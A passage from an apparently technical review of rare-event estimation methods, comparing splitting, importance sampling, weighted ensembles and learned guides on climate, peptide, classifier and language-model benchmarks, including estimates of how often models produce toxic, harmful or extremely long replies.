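Lucente and colleagues could record their transitions in ordinary simulations, but for an event with a probability of one in a billion per attempt, recording eight transitions would take about eight billion attempts. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre note in *Approximating committor functions* (2026) that labelling individual states by direct simulation requires no less computation.

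A neural network can learn partly without labels, because the committor at any state between the start and the target equals its average value a short time later. Training can penalise departures from this rule even when no run has succeeded. But any constant function also satisfies the rule, so the training data must include enough states near the start, where the committor is 0, and near the target, where it is 1. The data must also cover the routes in between, which ordinary runs rarely visit. Pigeon and colleagues therefore alternate splitting with learning, much like the nuclear-physics method that L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe, but they train a neural network on the paths from each run. They tested the method only on two-dimensional examples.

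Another way to get training data is to make the event artificially common. Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, did this for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. Their model has about 10,000 variables. They began with strong random noise, which made collapses frequent, and reduced it by a fifth at a time over nine rounds. After each round they rebuilt the score from the latest simulated paths to collapse, so that it measured progress along the average path.

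At each noise level, they compared scores over 100 splitting runs of 25 trajectories each. With the obvious score, the strength of the circulation, no run reached the rare event once the noise was low enough, so every estimate was zero. The learned score gave the smallest errors for probabilities from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, but these were still well above the theoretical minimum. For probabilities above about 10⁻⁵, direct simulation needed less computation to reach the same precision.

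When Esclapez and colleagues added a slow inflow of fresh water, relative errors came close to 10 in the hardest cases. This is the highest value possible with 100 runs, and it means that one run supplied almost the whole average. Training on noisy runs also relies on common collapses following much the same path as rare ones. In this model the average path changed only moderately as the noise fell, but Breitung's examples show that this isn't guaranteed.

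### Learning from reversed paths

Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, obtain successful paths by starting at the target. Their method, Foresight-SMC, applies to reversible processes, whose equilibrium behaviour looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. Suppose that such a process spends a share a of its time in the starting region and a share b in the rare target region. Let p be the probability that a path from the start is in the target after T steps, and r the probability that a path from the target is back in the start after T steps. Reversibility implies that

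a × p = b × r

r can be large even when p is tiny, because a system usually leaves a rare state easily. Reversing a path that relaxes from the target to the start gives an exact sample of a successful path. In one test, on a small peptide (a short chain of amino acids), b/a was 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. If 30% of the simulations from the target returned to the start, each of those would provide a training example, even though p would be only about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

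Fan and colleagues train two networks on these paths. One pushes particles towards the target, and the other scores them to determine which to copy. The algorithm, a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, corrects for every push and every copying choice with exact probability ratios, so the estimate is unbiased regardless of what the networks have learned.

The comparison of Foresight-SMC with splitting at equal computation used a chain of 64 sites, each of which can be in either of two phases. The rare event was the formation of a droplet of the less stable phase. Both methods estimated 66 probabilities, from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁶, each for a different starting condition or time limit. Both were limited to a total of about 1.3 billion evaluations of the energy and its gradient, including training for Foresight-SMC. On the 60 estimates that began from a single state, the typical error was a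 factor of 1.07 for Foresight-SMC and 1.34 for splitting. With three times as many evaluations, splitting's error fell to a factor of 1.19. Foresight-SMC used one trained model for all 66 estimates, while splitting had to start again for each, so Foresight-SMC could lose its advantage if only one probability is needed.

The peptide results are harder to compare, partly because the figures leave out training. For eight broad starting regions, the typical error was a factor of 1.14 for Foresight-SMC and about 2.2 for splitting, but splitting used between a quarter and two-thirds as many evaluations. For four narrow regions, splitting needed roughly 3 to 107 times as much work per estimate as Foresight-SMC for the same precision. Fan and colleagues also tried splitting with a score built from their trained classifier. With that score, splitting's error was slightly larger than with a hand-made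 geometric score on the broad regions and somewhat smaller on the narrow ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the learned components together, not from putting a better score into ordinary splitting.

Reversal doesn't work for a language model, because the model writes in one direction and has no equilibrium to return to. The method also needs samples from the target region in their natural proportions. For text, those samples would be a representative collection of the model's own harmful answers, which the developer lacks.

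### What takes the place of a true run

All these methods can determine whether a particular sample counts as the rare event. Dubourg and colleagues can run the full model of the roof. For the peptide, a sample counts if its angles fall within a defined range. Esclapez and colleagues switch off the noise at the time limit, let the ocean model continue, and see whether the circulation recovers.

For a written answer, the label usually comes from a judge. If the judge's label replaces I(x) in Dubourg and colleagues' formula, the formula corrects for the guiding score's errors but not the judge's. Text also lacks the smoothness that lets a Gaussian process use one run to predict results for nearby inputs, since changing "do" to "do not" can reverse an instruction's meaning.

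Text is easier in one respect, because an automated judge can usually label a finished answer in seconds. A developer can therefore apply the judge to every answer and use the learned score only to guide the sampling. A structural simulation may take minutes or hours, which tempts engineers to let the surrogate label most samples. For text, the closest equivalent of such a simulation is careful human reading. A developer could treat the judge as the surrogate, have people read a few hundred answers chosen in proportion to the judge's probability of harm, and compute the same correction factor. This would correct well for the judge's false alarms, but it would rarely find harmful answers that the judge rates as almost certainly safe, because almost none of them would reach a reader.

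## Tests on neural networks with an exactly computable score

A short calculation on a neural network's output can determine, without a judge, whether certain events happened, such as an image classifier giving the wrong label or a language model ranking a particular token first. Experiments on these events avoid the errors of a learned score. Any remaining bias must come from the sampling, the assumed distribution of inputs, or the reference value used to check the estimate.

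### Image classifiers

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest logit. Webb and colleagues generated random inputs by changing every pixel value in one image by a random amount, up to a fixed limit. Their score was the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the label that the classifier gave to the original image. The score is negative while the label stays the same and reaches zero when it changes.

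Their most conclusive test used a much smaller network, which reads six numbers describing two vehicles' paths and predicts whether the vehicles will collide. The test set contains 500 safety properties for this network. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of them can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting with 10,000 particles and 1,000 Metropolis steps per level found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172. A splitting run typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling.

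For violations with probabilities above about 3 in 10 million, direct sampling was accurate enough to check the splitting estimates. The two methods agreed closely when splitting kept the top 10% of particles at each level. Keeping 25% or 50% introduced a bias that grew as the events became rarer, even though the variance formula for independent samples suggests that keeping more particles should make the estimate more precise. The bias probably arises because a run that keeps half its particles needs about 3.3 times as many levels, and each level starts from copies that the Markov chain has not fully separated. More Metropolis steps helped at the larger fractions, but raising the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference.

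On photographs and handwritten digits, the estimates again matched direct sampling (up to five billion inputs per estimate) wherever the event was common enough to count directly. Photographs needed more Metropolis steps than digits because they have about four times as many input values. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the cut-off for reporting zero as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small a probability to check by direct sampling.

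### A benchmark for rare tokens

Wu and Hilton built their benchmark to test estimators on text, where a word can only be swapped for another word, unlike a pixel, which can change by a small amount. The benchmark uses three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. The rare event is that a chosen target token has the highest logit after a random prompt.

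The eight prompt distributions include strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, shouted text in capitals, English words and Spanish tokens. The tokens in each prompt are independent, so the "English" prompts are sequences of unrelated words. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each estimator about 65,000 model runs, so few that direct sampling would almost always return zero.

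Two of their four estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It measures how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average, using the gradient, and calls this s. It then draws the token with probability proportional to

original probability × exp(s/T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. This misses combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore puts the target's logit for the whole prompt in place of s. No simple formula generates such prompts, so a Markov chain changes one token at a time.

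The other two estimators fit a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolate, without looking for a prompt that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference, the simplest, fits a normal distribution to the target's margin, using its mean and standard deviation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the last activations before the logits, which are a list of numbers the network computes from its input. It splits this list into the component along one direction that matters for the target and everything else. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs the first part from each prompt with the second part from every other, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic samples from about 65,000 prompts.

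If both parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs roughly 1/√p samples to see an event of probability p, which is 10,000 samples for a one-in-100-million event. If only one part matters, QLD has no advantage over direct sampling. The parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they may still depend on each other, and that dependence biases the estimate. With far more samples, QLD's accuracy levelled off and stayed below that of the importance-sampling methods.

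Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, then

loss = r − log r − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling performed best, with ITGIS leading on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. On the four-layer model, MHIS had an average loss of 1.48, the same as overestimating every probability elevenfold. Using the best single number as the estimate for all targets gave a loss of 2.62.

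The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that raised zeros to a small positive number. They chose the curve by comparing estimates for other targets with those targets' reference values, which someone measuring an unknown probability would not have.

### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), avoids the difficulty of moving through text by moving through activations instead. In these models, the last 512 activations determine all the logits, so a particle can simply be a list of 512 numbers. The method works as follows:

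1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the last activations.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and mixing the 512 coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Before whitening, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and no single step size would suit them all.
3. Choose a prior, a simple density that stands in for the true distribution of whitened activations. GA-AMLS uses an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each coordinate. It resembles a normal distribution but makes large values much more common.
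4. Start 2,000 particles from recorded activations. The score of a particle is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the rare event begins at exactly zero.
5. Run adaptive splitting until the level reaches zero, with each level at the 60th percentile of the scores and 900 Markov chain steps per copy.

Each step of the chain proposes

u′ = u + h × g(u) + √(2h) × noise

where h is the step size and g is the gradient of the logarithm of the prior. Despite the method's name, this gradient does not point towards the target token. For a coordinate with value u it equals −6u/(5 + u²), which pulls the particle back towards typical activations. Progress towards the target comes only from the levels, because the chain rejects every proposal that scores below the current one. In tuning, a plain random walk had about twice the loss of the gradient-guided chain, even with twice as many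 steps.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, so it requires roughly 40 million scores. Each score requires only the last stage of the model's calculation, but GA-AMLS still took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance-sampling methods.

### How the choice of loss reverses the ranking

Parulekar and Liu compared the raw estimates, without a fitted curve. They therefore needed a loss that stays finite at zero, and they also wanted to control how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability p and an estimate e, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

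loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| (t + ε)^(−α) dt

with the integral running over all t between e and p. The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The first factor makes a tenfold error cost about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵, and an optional extra factor can give rarer events more weight. The exponent α sets the balance. Without ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 an estimate m times too high costs exactly as much as one m times too low.

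The average losses over the eight prompt distributions were:

| Penalty | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 312,000 | 84,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
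| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The importance-sampling methods went from best to worst because many of their raw estimates are zero. With α = 2 and Parulekar and Liu's ε, an estimate of zero for an event with probability 10⁻⁷ incurs a penalty of about 300,000, which depends on ε. These methods are unbiased in principle, so the zeros are another case of apparent bias.

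GA-AMLS performs better than QLD when the penalty treats overestimates and underestimates equally, except for a near tie on two layers, but it performs clearly worse under the α = 2 penalty. QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a few are far too low. The α = 2 penalty is 992 for an estimate a thousand times too low, but only 5.9 for one a thousand times too high.

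QLD tends to overestimate, so a developer who fears missed failures more than false alarms might prefer it. But it can also underestimate severely. On hexadecimal prompts with the two-layer model, QLD's average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. An overestimate in this range of probabilities can produce a loss of at most about 20, so QLD must have severely underestimated some targets.

None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. The best average in the table under the equal penalty is 17, the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of 110. A few targets with very large errors can raise an average that much, so the typical error may be smaller.

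The reference values are noisy too, with a relative error of 48% at 10⁻⁹, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. The benchmark also selects targets by their reference values, so its rarest group probably includes tokens that appeared in the reference samples more often than expected. An accurate estimate for such a token would look too low.

This noise is much smaller than the estimators' errors, but it matters for close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets that appeared least often in the reference samples, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model under the equal penalty. Its advantage comes from the rarer targets. QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models for targets with probabilities above about 5 in 10 million.

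### Why an exact score does not remove the bias

GA-AMLS computes its score exactly, and the score is zero exactly where the model switches to the target token, so the bias comes from the prior. Splitting estimates the probability that an activation drawn from the prior produces the target, while the benchmark is about the probability that a random prompt does. The two probabilities agree only if the prior matches the real activations in the region that produces the target, and few if any of the 65,536 recorded activations lie there.

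The prior is a rough match even for ordinary activations. It gives every coordinate the same Student-t distribution, with a scale of 1 and a variance of 5/3, although whitening has set the variance of the real coordinates to 1. It also treats the coordinates as independent. QLD makes a similar assumption, but GA-AMLS states it as a density that a user can replace.

To see how much the prior matters, Parulekar and Liu varied its tails on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, chosen as a hard case. They counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low:

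- With three degrees of freedom, which gives the heaviest tails, there were none.
- With the standard five, there was one.
- With ten, there were six.
- With a normal distribution, there were 11.

On two other prompt distributions, the tails made little difference. A prior that lets all the coordinates take large values together removed the one failure at five degrees of freedom, but a single target is weak evidence for preferring that prior.

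Slow mixing seems a less likely cause. The scores along a chain became nearly independent after about 9 to 13 steps, and each level allows 900 steps. But this check would not reveal a separate region that the chains never reach.

Repeated runs did not reveal the error. Over five runs on the same target, the estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.26 or less. Across targets, the error varied by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and prompt distribution. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance, so error bars computed from them would have been far too narrow.

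An activation may also correspond to no text at all, because the set of possible prompts is finite and the space of activations is continuous. If no prompt makes the model output a certain token, the true probability is zero, but the prior may still give that token a positive probability. The final particles are lists of numbers, so nobody can check them by giving them to the model as prompts. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining the estimates with tests on real inputs. They could measure the bias only because the models were small enough to sample directly billions of times.

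### Long and repetitive replies

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid both problems by making every particle a real prompt. Their method, RARETRAP, defines the prompt distribution by the procedure that generates it, so there is no separate prior to fit:

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, compute e = μ + C^(1/2) Q R z. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) in an openly available model, the surrogate. Q is a fixed random map into the embedding space, and R is a fixed random rotation that differs between positions.
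3. Choose the token whose embedding is nearest to e at each position, and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and compute the severity of its reply.

Because z is continuous, subset simulation can use Au and Beck's sampler from structural engineering. The tested model only has to accept prompts and return text, so the method also works on commercial models.

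Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of severity. One is the number of tokens in the reply, with 20,000 or more counting as the rare event. The other is repetition,

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where Dₙ is the share of distinct sequences among all runs of n tokens in the reply. The threshold is 0.99, which a reply reaches if, for example, only about 21% of its sequences of each length are distinct.

Each test began with 200 randomly drawn prompts. If at least 20 caused the event, the test stopped and used that fraction as the estimate. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on ten open-weight models, so the headline figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies to direct sampling of common events. The tests that needed subset simulation used 1,900 to 3,700 replies, with 1,000 samples per level.

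The estimated probabilities of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens for eight of the models were:

| Model | Surrogate: the tested model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 (direct) | 1.00 (direct) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 (direct) | 0.385 (direct) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 (direct) | 0.0093 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.350 (direct) | 0.160 (direct) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 (direct) | 0.018 |
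| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

The smallest probability for any open-weight model was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, for repetition in Qwen3-14B. Among commercial models, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an estimated 1.3% probability of passing 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that probability was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at high reasoning effort, and the probability of passing a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens at medium effort was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The prompts are mostly unreadable strings in mixed scripts, so these figures describe a controlled test rather than ordinary use. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

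Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. A different surrogate defines a different prompt distribution and therefore a different probability, so this change is not an error in the estimator.

### How well the length estimates hold up

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, two for each kind of severity. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

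At such probabilities, the possible saving from splitting is modest. RARETRAP used 2,800 replies to estimate a probability of 0.0033 for Qwen3-14B, with the same model as surrogate. Direct sampling with as many replies would find about nine events and have a relative error of 33%. Subset simulation would have an error of about 14% if its samples were independent, and correlation between samples raises that error. Comparing the methods by number of replies also overstates the advantage of splitting here, because its later levels are designed to produce much longer replies than direct sampling does.

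Some of the published estimates contradict each other. For Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, the estimated probability was 0.0039 for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and 0.0076 for replies of at least 32,768. Every reply that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the second probability cannot be larger under the same prompt distribution. The difference must come from sampling error or a new draw of the random map. With Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate, the estimated probability of repetition was 0.0037 for 20-token prompts, 0.00041 for 40-token prompts and 0.012 for 80-token prompts. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to tell real changes from noise.

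Tied scores bias the estimate. They occur because many values of z give the same prompt, and different prompts can give replies of equal length. In one run with 100 latent numbers instead of 200, the first two levels were both 275 tokens. When a level repeats, every sample above the first is also above the second, so the true conditional probability is 1. The algorithm still multiplies the estimate by 0.1, which makes it ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no probability for that run and acknowledge that their implementation does not correct for ties.

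Length is also not a very gradual score. In many runs the levels jumped from below 2,000 tokens straight to the 20,000-token threshold, because replies that fail to stop tend to continue until they reach the limit. Splitting works here if prompts that produce somewhat long replies are near prompts that produce endless ones. It could easily miss prompts that trigger an endless reply but whose neighbours all produce short ones, as in Breitung's examples, even though the token count is exact.

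### Why harm is different

If the event is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, counting tokens identifies it with 100% precision and recall, which avoids the errors a judge can make. Anyone can recompute the count from the stored reply. The same count can both guide the sampling and define the event without the risk of shared blind spots.

This holds only for the event as defined. If the developer's real concern is wasted computation, length is a proxy for it. A reply of twenty thousand tokens to an unreadable string is plainly a waste, but a user who asks for a complete program may want a reply that long. To count only wasteful replies to real requests, someone would have to judge what each request called for.

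Deciding whether an output is harmful always requires judgment, because harm depends on context and on whether any instructions given would work. A developer can instead choose a narrower event that can be checked exactly, such as a particular word appearing in the output. But Wu and Hilton point out that single tokens of concern would be easy to filter out, and that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long outputs or actions in the outside world. A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, which can't all be detected with a formula as simple as a token count.

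## Tests on written responses with a score that only guides sampling

Errors in a score that only guides the sampling affect the variance of an estimate but not its average, so experiments on text mainly need to test whether a practical guide lowers the variance enough to beat direct sampling. In the most detailed comparison so far, the best guides needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, and several others needed more.

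### Sorting unfinished answers into bins

That comparison comes from Liu and colleagues. Their Weighted Ensemble algorithm pauses at checkpoints every few tokens, sorts the unfinished answers to a fixed prompt into bins, and copies some from each bin. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced the original method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

Suppose that 1,000 unfinished answers each carry a weight of 0.001, and that a score puts most of them in a low bin. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of copies, whatever its weight:

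| Bin | Answers before | Total weight | Copies after | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 900 | 0.9 | 333 | 0.0027 |
| Middle score | 90 | 0.09 | 333 | 0.00027 |
| High score | 10 | 0.01 | 334 | 0.00003 |

If only answers in the high bin can end in harm, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the overall probability of harm is 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling with 1,000 answers would then have a relative error of 1,000%. This single reallocation reduces the error to about 180% without requiring the model to write more text.

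The reallocation also makes the low bin's contribution less precise, because that bin now has fewer particles and each counts for more. Suppose a bin contains a share π of ordinary answers, receives a share α of the copies and produces a share s of the harmful answers. It then contributes roughly s × π/α times the variance of direct sampling. If 30% of the harmful answers came from the low bin, it would contribute 0.3 × 0.9/0.333, or 0.81 times that variance, and the reallocation would hardly help. With ten bins instead of three, the low bin would get only a tenth of the copies and contribute 2.7 times the variance. The estimate would then be less precise than direct sampling, even though 70% of the harmful answers came from bins that received extra copies.

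Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the variance over a whole run. For a large number of particles N,

N × variance ≈ the sum over all checkpoints and bins of (π²/α) × (U + V)

V is again the variance of the chance of harm within a bin, and U measures how much that chance typically changes as the model writes up to the next checkpoint. Extra copies reduce the effect of U where the outcome is most uncertain. The method beats direct sampling only if the sum is less than p(1 − p).

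The derivation assumes bins fixed in advance, but the bins in the experiments depend on the answers in each run, so Liu and colleagues use the formula as an approximate diagnostic. They also prove an upper limit on the variance that holds for any choice of bins, but it is too loose to be useful for rare events. With 20 checkpoints, ten bins and 14,336 particles, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.08, thousands of times larger than a probability of 10⁻⁵.

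### Guiding with the model's internal representations

If the classifier that will label the finished answers also guides sampling, its early scores hardly distinguish the stories that will become toxic from those that won't. The classifier rates only what the model has already written, and the first sentence of a story that later turns toxic may be entirely harmless.

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, which the model uses to predict what comes next. These internal representations can contain information about the rest of an answer that does not yet show in the text. For the first part of each run, Liu and colleagues use them to group the unfinished answers by k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts points into a set number of groups so that each point is in the group with the nearest centre. At a checkpoint chosen in advance, they switch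 to bins based on the classifier's score. Switching this way does not bias the estimate.

Clusters have no order, so the algorithm can't favor the ones that lead to toxic stories. It gives each cluster the same number of copies, so unusual openings get more continuations than they otherwise would. This helps if the openings that lead to toxic text fall into small clusters, but it wastes samples if many of them are in the largest cluster, as in the ten-bin example.

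The method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Liu and colleagues suggest instead using either the classifier's score throughout the run or clusters of representations from a separate, openly available text model. Either might give a higher variance.

### Toxic stories

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained to write simple children's stories. The prompt describes a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room and tries to open it. The rare event is a finished story that a toxicity classifier scores above a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of this event as 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,048,576 direct samples.

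The paper compares several kinds of bins with two methods that learn to produce the rare event more often. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (twisted SMC) trains a separate guide. LMTailRisk, from Angell and colleagues, samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and reweights the results. Every method was limited to 14,336 samples per run, and the paper reports results over 40 runs. The first row below is a calculation of what direct sampling would achieve with the same number of samples.

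| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 9% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 6% | 2.02 |
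| Layer 4, average over tokens, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 11% | 0.62 |

The gain is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method, so a gain of two means the method needs half as many samples for the same precision. Liu and colleagues give no gains for twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, so the table's figures for these two methods were calculated with the same formula from the reported standard deviations. Both methods did worse than direct sampling. LMTailRisk did much better in tests by its developers, Angell and colleagues, where it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The difference may be due to the task or to how well each team tuned the method.

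With the classifier's score as the only guide, 97% of the final stories were toxic and only 6% of runs returned zero, but the estimates still varied more than those of direct sampling. Many of the toxic stories probably descended from the same few openings, so they provided less information than the same number of independent stories would have. With random bins, most runs returned zero, so the others must have averaged about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 20 times the reference, to produce the reported figure.

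Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by the distance between the average estimate and the reference. The best bins had an error of 1.0%, compared with 10.5% for twisted SMC and 49.7% for the classifier's score alone. These differences mean little because both the reference and the averages are uncertain. A probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in 1,048,576 samples corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a relative error of 28%. The average of 40 runs has an error of about 25% for the best bins and 60% for the classifier's score. Every average in the table is within about one standard error of the reference, as expected from unbiased methods.

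The scatter between runs is better evidence, but it's also uncertain. When very high estimates are rare, the standard deviation across a small number of runs depends heavily on whether any happen to occur. The number of runs is also unclear, because the share of zeros for each kind of bin is a multiple of 1/34 to the precision given, which doesn't fit 40 runs. Liu and colleagues also tried many layers and switching points, and the table in their main text shows only a selection. Some of the apparent advantage of the best two combinations probably comes from choosing them after seeing the results. One of the selected combinations, which used the latest token in layer 3, was no more precise than direct sampling.

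Even taken at face value, the best result has a relative error of about 160% in a single run. Reducing this to 10% would take about 3.7 million stories, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. In the idealised analysis of adaptive splitting, 14,336 draws would be enough to reach about 10%. No guide could achieve that for all text, because a story can turn toxic in a few words that nothing earlier in the story predicts. But the gap is so large that a better guide might still help considerably.

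### Answers to harmful requests

The second test used larger models and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with that benchmark's evaluator as the score. This time Liu and colleagues fixed the early guide in advance, using the average representation in the model's final layer, which had been fairly reliable across the story prompts. Each method had five runs of 1,024 samples, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, with a calculated spread for direct sampling in the last column.

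| Category | Reference | Representations, then score | Score only | LMTailRisk | Twisted SMC | Spread of 1,024 direct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 | ± 0.16 |

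The combined guide came closest to the reference in all three categories, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But these events are hundreds to thousands of times as common as the toxic stories, so direct sampling already works well. The average of five direct runs with the same budget would typically be within 9%, 7% and 28% of the truth. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, as in the story test, the combined guide was about as precise as direct sampling for disinformation and less precise for hate and harassment.

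The guide also did little to increase the number of harmful answers. In the hate and harassment category, 2.3% of answers from the guided runs were harmful, compared with 3.8% from direct sampling. In the illegal goods category, the share rose from 0.25% to 0.61%. The estimates in that category had less than half the standard deviation expected from direct sampling, which suggests a fivefold gain. However, a standard deviation from five runs can easily be too low by a factor of two or more, so the real gain could be much smaller or absent.

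The twisted SMC results look odd. The estimate for hate and harassment was about a fifth of the reference, with little scatter, even though direct sampling would find almost 40 harmful answers in every run. A correctly weighted estimate should not be this low for such a common event unless the guide steers sampling away from an important type of harmful answer. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the guide was badly trained than that the method is weak. Weighted Ensemble has a practical advantage here because it needs no training, and Liu and colleagues report that it took less time than the two learned methods.

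Neither test covers the most important case, which is events in larger models that are too rare for direct sampling to measure. The evidence for larger models is limited to more common events, and the evidence for rarer events comes from a small model that writes children's stories.

### Lowering the threshold afterwards

Developers may change their definition of harm after a run has finished. Liu and colleagues tested this case with another story prompt, about a rhinoceros in a big forest. They ran each method with a toxicity threshold of 5, then used the same stories to estimate how often the score exceeds 4.5, 4 and 3.

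Direct sampling put the probability at 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ for the original threshold and 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ for the lowest. All the methods came close to the direct estimate at the original threshold. At the lowest, Weighted Ensemble with layer 4 gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, but twisted SMC gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and LMTailRisk 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, both roughly 60% below the direct estimate. About 300 of the directly sampled stories exceeded the lowest threshold, so the direct estimate has an error of only 6% there, which is much too small to explain the gap.

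The learned methods fell short because they had trained to produce stories that score above 5, the original threshold. Nearly all the probability they missed lay between that threshold and the new one. Twisted SMC found only 27% of the probability in that range, and LMTailRisk found 31%. A perfectly trained method would do even worse, because it would never produce a story below the original threshold and reweighting can't recover stories that were never produced. Weighted Ensemble keeps some particles in every occupied bin, including the bins for lower scores.

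This was a mild change, because the new event includes only stories that score slightly lower on the same scale. A developer might instead decide that a different kind of text is harmful, and the old classifier might score that text very low. Weighted Ensemble could then show severe apparent bias, because those stories would be in bins where each particle has a large weight.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

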